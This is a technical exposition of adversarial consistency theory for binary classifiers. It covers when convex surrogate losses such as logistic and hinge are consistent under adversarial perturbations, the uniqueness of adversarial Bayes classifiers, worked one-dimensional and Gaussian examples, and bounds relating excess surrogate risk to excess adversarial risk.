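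Other optimal attacks can create ties. If only a third of those positive examples move, η′ equals 1/2 between 0.125 and 0.25, but the Bayes risk remains 0.1. This is why the third statement requires only that some optimal attack has no ties.

The minimax theorems give a function η̂ that acts as the label probability under attack. Frank shows that predicting +1 where η̂ > 1/2 and predicting +1 where η̂ ≥ 1/2 both give adversarial Bayes classifiers, which differ only at ties, where η̂ = 1/2. At a tie, a score of 0 minimizes the conditional risk of a convex loss, so a function can take tiny values of either sign there with almost no increase in surrogate risk.

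### The proof in both directions

Suppose first that ties have probability zero under some optimal attack, and let f₁, f₂, … be functions whose adversarial surrogate risk tends to its minimum. As in the 2023 consistency proof, the surrogate excess risk of f_n on the attacked data tends to 0, and so does the response gap (the extra loss from attacking f_n directly). The next step of that proof is that scores near 0 have a surrogate excess above some fixed positive amount. For a convex loss, this holds only away from ties.

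For each r > 0, Frank proves that there are constants α_r > 0 and k_r > 0 that apply at every attacked point where η′ differs from 1/2 by at least r. If the score at such a point does not have the sign of the likelier label, or its size is at most α_r, then its surrogate excess is at least k_r. For the logistic loss with r = 0.1, one can take α_r = 0.2 and k_r = 0.005. Since the average excess tends to 0, scores with the wrong sign or too small a size become rare at these points.

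Where the scores pass the test, the 2023 argument about the response gap applies unchanged, with α_r as the threshold. The fixed attack therefore causes almost as many errors there as an attack designed for f_n.

This leaves only the points where η′ is within r of 1/2. Ties have probability zero, so the share of these points shrinks to 0 as r does. The adversarial risk of f_n therefore tends to the Bayes risk of the attacked data, which is R*_adv.

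This half of the proof does not need a density. When a distribution's lowest adversarial risk is 0, no attack can create a tie, so the proof also covers every such distribution and recovers the earlier result of Meunier and colleagues. But it gives no rate that holds for all distributions. For the logistic loss with r = 0.01, taking α_r = 0.02 makes k_r only about 0.00005.

For the converse, suppose that uniqueness fails. The regions η̂ > 1/2 and η̂ ≥ 1/2 are then not equivalent, so there is a set B between them that is not the +1 region of any adversarial Bayes classifier. Let f_n(x) be

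- the best score for the label probability η̂(x), where η̂(x) ≠ 1/2
- 1/n at ties inside B
- −1/n at ties outside B.

The adversarial surrogate risk of f_n tends to its minimum because 0 is an optimal score at a tie. But f_n predicts +1 exactly on B for every n, so its adversarial risk stays at the same value above R*_adv. If the best score is infinite, Frank truncates f_n, which does not change its predictions. The uniform ball is the special case where every point is a tie.

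The converse needs a density because equivalence, as defined, is not always transitive for data at isolated points. For example, if half the data is at −ε with label −1 and half is at ε with label +1, the classifiers that predict +1 for x > 0, for x ≥ 0 and everywhere are all optimal. Frank shows that the first is equivalent to the second and the second to the third, but the first is not equivalent to the third. The statements about errors on negative examples and about ties remain equivalent to each other without a density, and Frank suggests using them as the definition in that case.

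Unequal class frequencies can remove ties. In the earlier noiseless example with positive inputs spread around 0 and negative inputs around 1.5, an optimal attack moves both classes onto the interval from 0.65 to 0.85, where every point is a tie. If 60% of the data are positive instead of 50%, the same attack is still optimal but gives η′ = 0.6, so the logistic and hinge losses are consistent.

### Two normal distributions

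Suppose the two classes are equally frequent, and the negative and positive examples are normally distributed with means −1 and 1 and variance 1. The classifier that predicts +1 for x > 0 incurs an adversarial loss on a positive example when x ≤ ε. This has probability Φ(ε − 1), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. By symmetry, this probability is the same for negative examples, so the adversarial risk is Φ(ε − 1).

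For ε < 1 this is the minimum, because moving every positive example left by ε and every negative example right by ε produces two normal distributions with means 1 − ε and −(1 − ε), whose Bayes risk is also Φ(ε − 1). This attack is therefore optimal. It creates a tie between the classes only at x = 0, which has probability zero, so the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy.

At ε = 1 the adversary can make the two distributions identical. The lowest adversarial risk is then 1/2, and both constant classifiers attain it. One makes all its errors on negative examples and the other on positive ones, so uniqueness fails for every ε ≥ 1.

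| ε | Adversarial risk of the threshold at 0 | Lowest adversarial risk | Best function for the logistic loss | Unique up to degeneracy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.227 | 0.227 | 1.5x | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.309 | 0.309 | x | yes |
| 0.9 | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.2x | yes |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | no |
| 1.5 | 0.691 | 0.500 | 0 | no |

This agrees with Frank's result in the companion paper. For two equally frequent normal distributions with the same variance, uniqueness holds exactly when ε is less than half the distance between the means. When ε equals half that distance, Frank lists the two constants and the threshold midway between the means as optimal classifiers. In fact, every threshold is optimal at that radius, but this does not change the conclusion.

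For ε < 1, adversarial training with the logistic loss is therefore consistent on these data. The function 2(1 − ε)x, the log-odds of the label under the optimal attack, minimizes the adversarial logistic risk. For ε = 1.5, the training is not consistent. The linear functions x/n have an adversarial logistic risk of 0.720 at n = 10 and 0.696 at n = 100, which tends to the minimum of 0.693 as n grows. But their adversarial risk stays at 0.691, while a constant prediction would achieve 0.5.

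The change at ε = 1 is less abrupt than the theorem suggests. A function with tiny values of both signs in every ball has an adversarial risk of 1 and an adversarial logistic risk close to log 2. That logistic risk is 0.111 above the minimum of 0.582 at ε = 0.5, but only 0.005 above the minimum at ε = 0.9. The loss is consistent at both radii, but at ε = 0.9 training has to get much closer to the minimum surrogate risk to rule out such a function.

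Normal distributions that differ in spread give a different result. Suppose both classes have mean 0 and are equally frequent, with a standard deviation of 1 for the positive class and 2 for the negative class. Frank shows that for every ε, the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy and predicts +1 on an interval around 0. The interval extends to ±1.36 without an adversary and to ±2.35 at ε = 0.5. Convex losses are consistent here at every radius, though at ε = 1 the optimal classifier has an adversarial risk of 0.494, barely below the 0.5 of a constant classifier.

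### Finding every adversarial Bayes classifier on a line

For one-dimensional data with a density, the companion paper gives a general procedure. It relies on a theorem that every adversarial Bayes classifier is equivalent up to degeneracy to a regular one, in which each interval of constant prediction is longer than 2ε. This is because an interval shorter than 2ε cannot contain a whole ball of radius ε, so predicting +1 there doesn't make any positive example robust and can only make negative ones vulnerable to attack. So switching the interval to the surrounding prediction never raises the adversarial risk.

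In a regular classifier, the ends of the intervals do not interact, and calculus gives a condition for each. Let a be the left end of an interval where the prediction is +1. Moving a slightly to the right exposes positive examples near a + ε and protects negative examples near a − ε. At an optimum the two effects balance, and the same argument applies to a right end b:

p₊(a + ε) = p₋(a − ε) and p₋(b + ε) = p₊(b − ε).

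For the balance point to be a minimum and not a maximum, the derivatives must also satisfy

p₊′(a + ε) ≥ p₋′(a − ε) and p₋′(b + ε) ≥ p₊′(b − ε).

These conditions apply where the densities are smooth. If a density jumps, one also has to consider the points at distance ε from each jump. Frank then finds all adversarial Bayes classifiers, up to equivalence, in four steps:

1. Find all points that satisfy the conditions for a left end or a right end.
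2. Form every regular classifier with those ends, including the two constants.
3. Work out which of these would be equivalent up to degeneracy if they were optimal.
4. Compare the adversarial risks of those that remain.

Another theorem is often enough for the third step. If the data occupy an interval and both labels are possible at almost every input, the only degenerate sets are the classifier's boundary points and the points that no example can reach.

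Take p₊(x) = (1 − x)/3 and p₋(x) = (1 + x)/6 on [−1, 1], so that two-thirds of the data are positive. The balance conditions give one candidate for each kind of end, a = (1 − ε)/3 and b = (1 + ε)/3. The slope of p₊ is −1/3 and that of p₋ is 1/6, so a fails the condition on the derivatives and b passes. This leaves three classifiers:

| Prediction | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|
| −1 everywhere | 2/3 |
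| +1 everywhere | 1/3 |
| +1 up to (1 + ε)/3, then −1 | (2/9)(1 + ε)² |

The third classifier is optimal until its risk reaches 1/3, at ε = √1.5 − 1 ≈ 0.225. Beyond that radius, the constant +1 is optimal. At the crossover both are optimal, but the constant's adversarial risk of 0.333 comes entirely from negative examples, while the third classifier has 0.222 from negative examples and 0.111 from positive ones. Uniqueness therefore fails at this one radius, and convex losses are consistent at all the others.

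### Low label noise does not guarantee uniqueness

A third example in the companion paper fails at every radius. The inputs are uniform on [−1, 1], and the label is +1 with probability 1/4 for x ≤ 0 and 3/4 for x > 0. These data satisfy the Massart condition with c = 1/4, and the ordinary Bayes classifier is unique. But for ε ≤ 1/3, every threshold between −ε and ε attains the minimum adversarial risk, (1 + 3ε)/4. Moving the threshold to the right exposes positive examples and protects negative ones at the same rate, so the balance condition holds throughout the interval.

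An optimal attack moves the positive examples between 0 and 2ε, and the negative examples between −2ε and 0, onto the interval from −ε to ε, where the two classes become equally likely. With ε = 0.1, the best logistic score is −0.875 below −0.1, 0 between −0.1 and 0.1, and 0.875 above 0.1. Replacing the middle value with 1/n on the left half of the interval and −1/n on the right half gives a sequence of scores whose adversarial logistic risk tends to its minimum as n grows. However, their adversarial classification risk is 0.4 for every n, compared with an optimum of 0.325.

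The Massart condition must hold after the attack to guarantee consistency. Frank notes that in this example it holds for the original data but fails under every optimal attack.

This failure depends on an exact balance. If the probability of +1 for x > 0 is 0.8 instead of 0.75, the threshold at −ε is the only optimal one for ε < 1/3. The optimal attack then gives η′ = 0.516 in the middle interval, so the logistic loss is consistent. At ε = 0.1, however, the function with tiny scores in the wrong order has an adversarial logistic risk only about 0.00008 above the minimum. Its adversarial risk is 0.38, compared with an optimum of 0.30. In a training run, this case would probably be indistinguishable from an exact tie.

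In the 2025 paper on risk bounds, Frank calls the distributions on which convex losses fail "rather atypical". The examples support this for classes with unequal frequencies, where uniqueness often fails only at isolated radii. No general theorem establishes it, and Frank lists when uniqueness holds for well-behaved distributions as an open problem. For equally frequent classes, uniqueness fails at every radius large enough to make a constant classifier optimal, because both constant classifiers are then optimal.

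### Checking uniqueness on real data

The one-dimensional procedure does not extend to images because it needs a regular classifier in every equivalence class, and in higher dimensions such a classifier may not exist. Frank cites a distribution that Bungert and colleagues constructed, for which no adversarial Bayes classifier has a boundary that balls can touch from both sides at every point. The companion paper proves a one-sided version for data with a density. Every adversarial Bayes classifier is then equivalent to one whose +1 region is a union of balls of radius ε, and also to one whose −1 region is such a union, but a single classifier need not have both properties.

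The condition on ties still applies in any dimension, and it can be checked without listing all the optimal classifiers. One example has two equally frequent classes, normally distributed with means μ and −μ and variance 1 in every direction, and Euclidean perturbations. For ε < ‖μ‖, moving each class toward the other by ε is an optimal attack, because the Bayes risk after this attack, Φ(ε − ‖μ‖), equals the adversarial risk of predicting the sign of μ · x. Ties occur only on a hyperplane, which has probability zero, so convex losses are consistent on these data in any dimension.

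This calculation requires a formula for the distribution, which image datasets don't have. Using the sample in place of the population gives misleading answers. Suppose a positive and a negative training image are within 2ε of each other, and neither is that close to any other image of the opposite class. An optimal attack on the sample must move both images to a common point, where η′ is exactly 1/2. The sample then has a tie of positive probability, even if the population has none.

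If the classes are more than 2ε apart, the lowest adversarial risk is 0, so there is no need to test for uniqueness. A single pair of images from different classes within 2ε of each other shows that the classes are not this far apart. Finding no such pair in a sample doesn't prove that they are, because images outside the sample could be closer.

Two further limits apply to trained image classifiers. The theorem covers only two classes, and Frank leaves the multiclass case open. It also assumes the learner can use any measurable function, so proving uniqueness for an image distribution would still not show that a convex loss is consistent within a particular network architecture.

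## 2025: How fast adversarial risk falls with surrogate risk

A training run ends with a surrogate risk above its minimum, and consistency does not determine how small this excess must be for the adversarial risk to be near its own minimum. Even on data where the logistic loss is consistent, an excess logistic risk of 0.01 can accompany an excess adversarial risk of more than 0.5. Frank's 2025 paper on risk bounds, in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, gives inequalities that bound the excess adversarial risk in terms of the excess surrogate risk. They apply to binary classification where the learner can use any measurable function and φ is again continuous, non-increasing and tends to 0 for large margins.

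### When some classifier has zero adversarial risk

The simplest bound applies when R*_adv = 0:

R_adv(f) ≤ R_adv,φ(f) / φ(0).

The 2022 consistency result of Meunier and colleagues for such distributions is based on this inequality. Scaling up the scores of a robust classifier brings the lowest surrogate risk to 0, so a model's excess surrogate risk equals its surrogate risk.

For the logistic loss with natural logarithms, φ(0) is 0.693, so if the adversarial surrogate risk is 0.05, the adversarial risk is at most about 0.072. For the hinge and exponential losses, φ(0) is 1, so the same surrogate risk gives a bound of 0.05.

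The constant cannot be smaller. Suppose a model gives very large correct scores to 70% of the examples and scores barely on the wrong side of 0 to the rest. Its adversarial logistic risk is about 0.208 and its adversarial risk is 0.3, which equals the limit. A model that gives every example a correct score of 0.2 throughout the ball has a much higher logistic risk, 0.598, but makes no errors. A lower surrogate risk therefore lowers the limit on the error, but not necessarily the error itself. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* does not make this distinction when it claims that minimizing a surrogate upper bound is guaranteed to decrease the classification error.

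The scaling step fails when the weights have a fixed norm. For unit-norm linear models on the unit ball with ε = 0.1, the margin under attack is at most 0.9, so the logistic loss is at least 0.341. The bound is therefore at least 0.49, even for a model that is robust at every input.

### A linear bound for noisy labels

When R*_adv is positive, the bound depends on the label probabilities after an attack. Let η′ be the probability of the label +1 at each point after some attack that is optimal for φ, and suppose that |η′ − 1/2| ≥ c at almost every attacked point. This is the Massart condition, applied to the attacked data instead of the original data. Write

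D = φ(0) − C*_φ(1/2 − c)

for the least that a score of 0 can add to the conditional surrogate risk at such a point. If D is positive, Frank proves that

R_adv(f) − R*_adv ≤ ((3 + √5)/2) · (R_adv,φ(f) − R*_adv,φ) / D.

The constant (3 + √5)/2 is about 2.618. Without it, the inequality would be the ordinary Massart bound.

For losses that are adversarially consistent on every distribution, D is positive even at c = 0, so the bound needs no condition on the data. For a convex loss, D is 0 at c = 0, and only data with c > 0 have a bound of this kind. The table gives the full factor by which the theorem multiplies the surrogate excess:

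| Loss | c = 0.25 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.016 | c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 5.2 | 13 | 82 | no bound |
| Logistic | 20 | 130 | 5,100 | no bound |
| Sigmoid shifted by 1 | 5.4 | 7.9 | 11 | 11 |
| ρ-margin | 3.5 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 5.2 |

As c shrinks, the hinge factor grows like 1/c and the logistic factor like 1/c². Frank notes that the constant may not be optimal. It is not optimal for the ρ-margin loss, because the earlier linear bound has a factor of 1 for every distribution.

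In an example from the paper that illustrates the condition, the inputs are uniform on two intervals, from −1 − δ to −δ and from δ to 1 + δ. The label is +1 with probability 1/4 on the left interval and 3/4 on the right. For ε ≤ δ, a function that takes one value for inputs below 0 and another for inputs above 0 has the same surrogate risk with and without an adversary. Leaving the data in place is therefore an optimal attack, and c is 0.25 both before and after it.

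The gap between the intervals is essential. With δ = 0, the data are the same as in the earlier example, where the attack created ties and convex losses were inconsistent. Raising the probability on the right from 0.75 to 0.8 removed the ties but left c at only about 0.016 after the attack, which is why the table includes that value. Frank does not establish which conditions on the original data guarantee a positive c after the attack, except when R*_adv = 0, where c is 1/2.

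With the gap, D is 0.131 for the logistic loss and the factor is 20. An excess logistic risk of 0.005 then limits the excess adversarial risk to at most 0.1, and lowering this bound to 0.01 requires an excess logistic risk of 0.0005.

A direct calculation for these data gives a smaller factor. Since the adversary doesn't raise the lowest surrogate risk, one can compare the two losses input by input. A function that changes sign in the ball adds 0.75 to the adversarial conditional risk, and one with the wrong sign throughout the ball adds 0.5. Either adds at least 0.131 to the surrogate conditional risk. A factor of 0.75/0.131, or about 5.7, is therefore enough, and the general theorem's factor is 3.5 times as large.

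### The proof of the linear bound

The proof is a quantitative version of the 2023 argument for consistency. It starts with an attack that is optimal for φ and meets the condition with constant c. Frank shows that an attack optimal for φ is also optimal for the adversarial 0-1 loss, so both excess risks split into the excess risk of f on the attacked data and the extra loss that the adversary can cause by responding to f. For the surrogate, this extra loss is the response gap.

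Consider a positive example that the attack moves from x to x*. Choose a score β > 0 with φ(β) = φ(0) − tD, where t is a number between 0 and 1. There are three possibilities:

- The adversary gains no error by responding to f, because f is already wrong at x* or is right on the whole ball around x. The ordinary Massart bound then limits the excess error at x* to 1/D times the surrogate excess there.
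- The score at x* is at least β, but f is wrong somewhere else in the ball. The worst loss in the ball is at least φ(0), and the loss at x* is at most φ(β), so the response gap is at least tD. The extra error is therefore at most 1/(tD) times the response gap.
- The score at x* is between 0 and β, and f is wrong somewhere else in the ball. The conditional surrogate risk at x* is then at least φ(β), which is at least (1 − t)D above its minimum. The extra error is at most 1/((1 − t)D) times this surrogate excess. But +1 may be the less likely label at x*, and the same surrogate excess must then cover the ordinary excess error too, which adds 1/D to the factor.

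The total factor is the larger of 1/t and 1 + 1/(1 − t), divided by D. Increasing t lowers 1/t and raises the other expression, so the factor is smallest when the two are equal. They are equal at t = (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382, where both are (3 + √5)/2. The same argument applies to negative examples.

In the logistic example with c = 0.25, β is about 0.10. An extra error at a point with a higher score requires a response gap of at least 0.050. At a point with a lower positive score, it requires a surrogate excess of at least 0.081.

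### Why no bound for convex losses covers every distribution

A variant of the uniform-ball example shows how much one could improve the factor. Let the inputs be uniform on the ball of radius ε around 0, let each input have label +1 with probability 1/2 + c, and let f_n again take tiny values of both signs within reach of every input. As n grows, the excess surrogate risk of f_n tends to D. The adversary always succeeds against f_n, so f_n has adversarial risk 1, while the constant prediction +1 has adversarial risk 1/2 − c. The excess adversarial risk of f_n is therefore 1/2 + c for every n.

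Therefore, no valid factor for a given c can be smaller than (1/2 + c)/D. This lower limit is 1/φ(0) when c = 1/2, 1 for the ρ-margin loss, and 5.7 for the logistic loss in the example with two intervals. In all three cases, it is the best possible factor. Frank's factor is never more than 5.24 times this limit, so the theorem has the right dependence on D and only its constant could be improved.

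For a convex loss, D tends to 0 as c does, but the excess adversarial risk of f_n stays at or above 1/2. At c = 0.01, the excess logistic risk tends to 0.0002, while the excess adversarial risk is 0.51. Frank and Niles-Weed used the case c = 0, in which convex losses are inconsistent. Convex losses are consistent for every c > 0, because the attack that leaves the data in place creates no ties. So even among distributions where the logistic loss is consistent, no single function that tends to 0 with the excess surrogate risk can bound the excess adversarial risk for all of them.

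### A bound that depends on the whole distribution

Many distributions have values of η′ arbitrarily close to 1/2 without having ties, so no positive c works for them. For convex losses on such data, Frank gives a third bound, which requires the adversarial Bayes classifier to be unique up to degeneracy. Take an optimal attack for φ without ties, and let h(r) be the share of attacked data with |η′ − 1/2| ≤ r. Let H be the smallest concave function that is never below h. If the surrogate excess risk of f is z, and θ = ψ⁻¹(z/6), then

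R_adv(f) − R*_adv ≤ 6θ + 6√(−2e H(θ) ln(2H(θ))).

The formula applies while H(θ) is at most 1/(2e), about 0.18. Beyond that point the derivation gives 1 in place of the square root. (The printed theorem takes the smaller of 1 and the square root throughout, which is too small for larger values of H because the root falls back to 0 as H approaches 1/2.)

The term 6θ comes from ordinary classification, where ψ⁻¹ converts excess surrogate risk into error. The square root depends on how much of the attacked data is close to a tie. If there are no ties, H(0) is 0 and the bound tends to 0 as z does, but slowly if many values of η′ are near 1/2.

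The proof uses the same three cases, with a threshold β that depends on η′. Near a tie, an extra error requires very little surrogate excess, so the proof must average a quantity that can be arbitrarily large. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds this average but introduces a square root. The number 6 comes from adding up three cases for each of two labels, and Frank regards it as an artefact of the method.

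The bound is very weak in practice. The two normal distributions from the section on uniqueness, with means −1 and 1, variance 1 and equal class frequencies, give an example. With ε = 0.5, the optimal attack moves the means to −0.5 and 0.5, and H(θ) is about 2.8θ for small θ. For the logistic loss, the right-hand side drops below 1 only when the excess surrogate risk is below about 2 × 10⁻⁷. It drops below 0.1 only when the excess is below about 7 × 10⁻¹², which is far less than the rounding error of single-precision arithmetic.

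The proof accounts for only part of this weakness, because a small excess surrogate risk can accompany a much larger excess adversarial risk. On these data, the function f(x) = x minimizes the adversarial logistic risk. If f is changed only between −0.1 and 0.1, to 1/n on the left half of that interval and −1/n on the right half, then as n grows the excess logistic risk tends to about 0.00003, while the excess adversarial risk is about 0.036. Frank's bound at this surrogate excess is 2.7, which is uninformative because the excess adversarial risk can never exceed 1.

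The excess adversarial risk can still fall as slowly as the cube root of the excess logistic risk, which rules out a linear or even a square-root bound for these data. Making the altered interval ten times narrower reduces the excess adversarial risk by a factor of about ten, but the excess logistic risk by a factor of about a thousand.

On the attacked data, the altered function adds only about 0.0018 to the ordinary error, because both labels are almost equally likely near 0 and a wrong sign there adds little error. But an adversary who responds to the function can cause an error on almost every example that the original attack moves into the interval, whatever the example's label.

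### Choosing the threshold after training

All these bounds assume that the classifier predicts +1 exactly where the score is positive. *On achieving optimal adversarial test error* (Li and Telgarsky, 2023) drops this assumption. It shows that a predictor with a nearly optimal adversarial convex loss also has a nearly optimal adversarial 0-1 loss if one chooses its threshold well.

For the hinge loss, a short calculation shows why. Clipping all scores to the range from −1 to 1 never raises the hinge loss, so we can assume they lie in that range. Each threshold s in the range gives a classifier that predicts +1 where f(x) > s. If m is the lowest score in the ball around a positive example, the adversary can cause an error for every threshold from m to 1. These thresholds form an interval of length 1 − m, which is also the example's adversarial hinge loss. For a negative example with highest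 score M in its ball, the interval length and the loss are both 1 + M.

The adversarial hinge risk is therefore the integral of the adversarial risk over all thresholds from −1 to 1, or twice the average. No threshold gives a risk below R*_adv, and an adversarial Bayes classifier with scores 1 and −1 has a hinge risk of exactly 2R*_adv. It follows that

(lowest excess adversarial risk over thresholds) ≤ ½ · (excess adversarial hinge risk).

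This inequality holds for every distribution, including those on which the hinge loss is inconsistent. In the uniform-ball example, f_n takes only the values 1/n and −1/n, so thresholding it at 1/n gives a constant classifier, which is optimal. Much of the inconsistency of convex losses thus comes from fixing the threshold at 0 when many scores are close to 0.

Choosing the threshold requires estimating the adversarial risk at each candidate, using fresh data and a strong attack. But this is a search over one number, which is much easier than retraining a network with a non-convex loss.

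### From a surrogate bound to a trained network

A surrogate bound starts from the true adversarial surrogate risk over the whole population. Training a network doesn't measure this quantity. It measures an average loss over a finite sample, at perturbations that an imperfect search has found. Four further conditions separate a good surrogate bound from a guarantee for the network:

- **Inner maximization.** The search must find perturbations whose loss is close to the largest in each ball. Otherwise the measured loss is too low.
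- **Optimization.** Gradient descent must bring the training loss close to the lowest value that the network can reach, although the problem is non-convex.
- **Estimation.** The average loss on the sample must be close to the average over the population.
- **Approximation.** The network must be able to represent functions whose surrogate risk is close to R*_adv,φ.

When R*_adv = 0, failures of optimization or approximation are visible because they leave the surrogate risk high, but failures of the attack search or of generalization are not. Suppose the training loss under attack is 0.05 for the logistic loss, a perfect search would have found 0.09, and the average over the population is 0.20. The bound on the adversarial risk is then 0.29, instead of the 0.072 computed from the training loss.

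With noisy labels, computing the excess also requires knowing R*_adv,φ, because a surrogate risk of 0.6 could come from a poor model or from unavoidable noise. The minimax theorem of Frank and Niles-Weed partly solves this. For any permitted attack, the lowest ordinary surrogate risk on the attacked population is a lower bound on R*_adv,φ, and subtracting that bound from the model's surrogate risk gives an upper limit on the excess. But computing the bound requires the label probabilities of the attacked population, which a sample of images does not provide.

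Any estimation error also raises the surrogate bound's limit on the adversarial risk. If this error were 1/√N for N training examples, a million examples would give an error of 0.001. For the logistic loss, that would add 0.02 to the limit if c = 0.25 but make the limit useless if c = 0.016. For the two normal distributions, reaching the surrogate excess that guarantees 0.1 would take more than 10²² examples.

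Frank names the interaction between these bounds and sample size as an open problem. In ordinary classification, Mahdavi and colleagues (2014) combined the two and, according to Frank, observed that convex losses with good sample complexity typically have weaker surrogate bounds. She also cites Liu and colleagues (2024) on the approximation error of the adversarial surrogate risk.

*On achieving optimal adversarial test error* connects more of the parts. Besides the result on thresholds, it proves that continuous functions can come arbitrarily close to the best adversarial risk of any measurable function. It also gives a generalization bound for networks whose weights stay near their initial values, and shows that adversarial training reaches an optimal predictor in idealized settings. In practice, training often moves the weights far from their initial values, and the attacks it uses are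 not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation.
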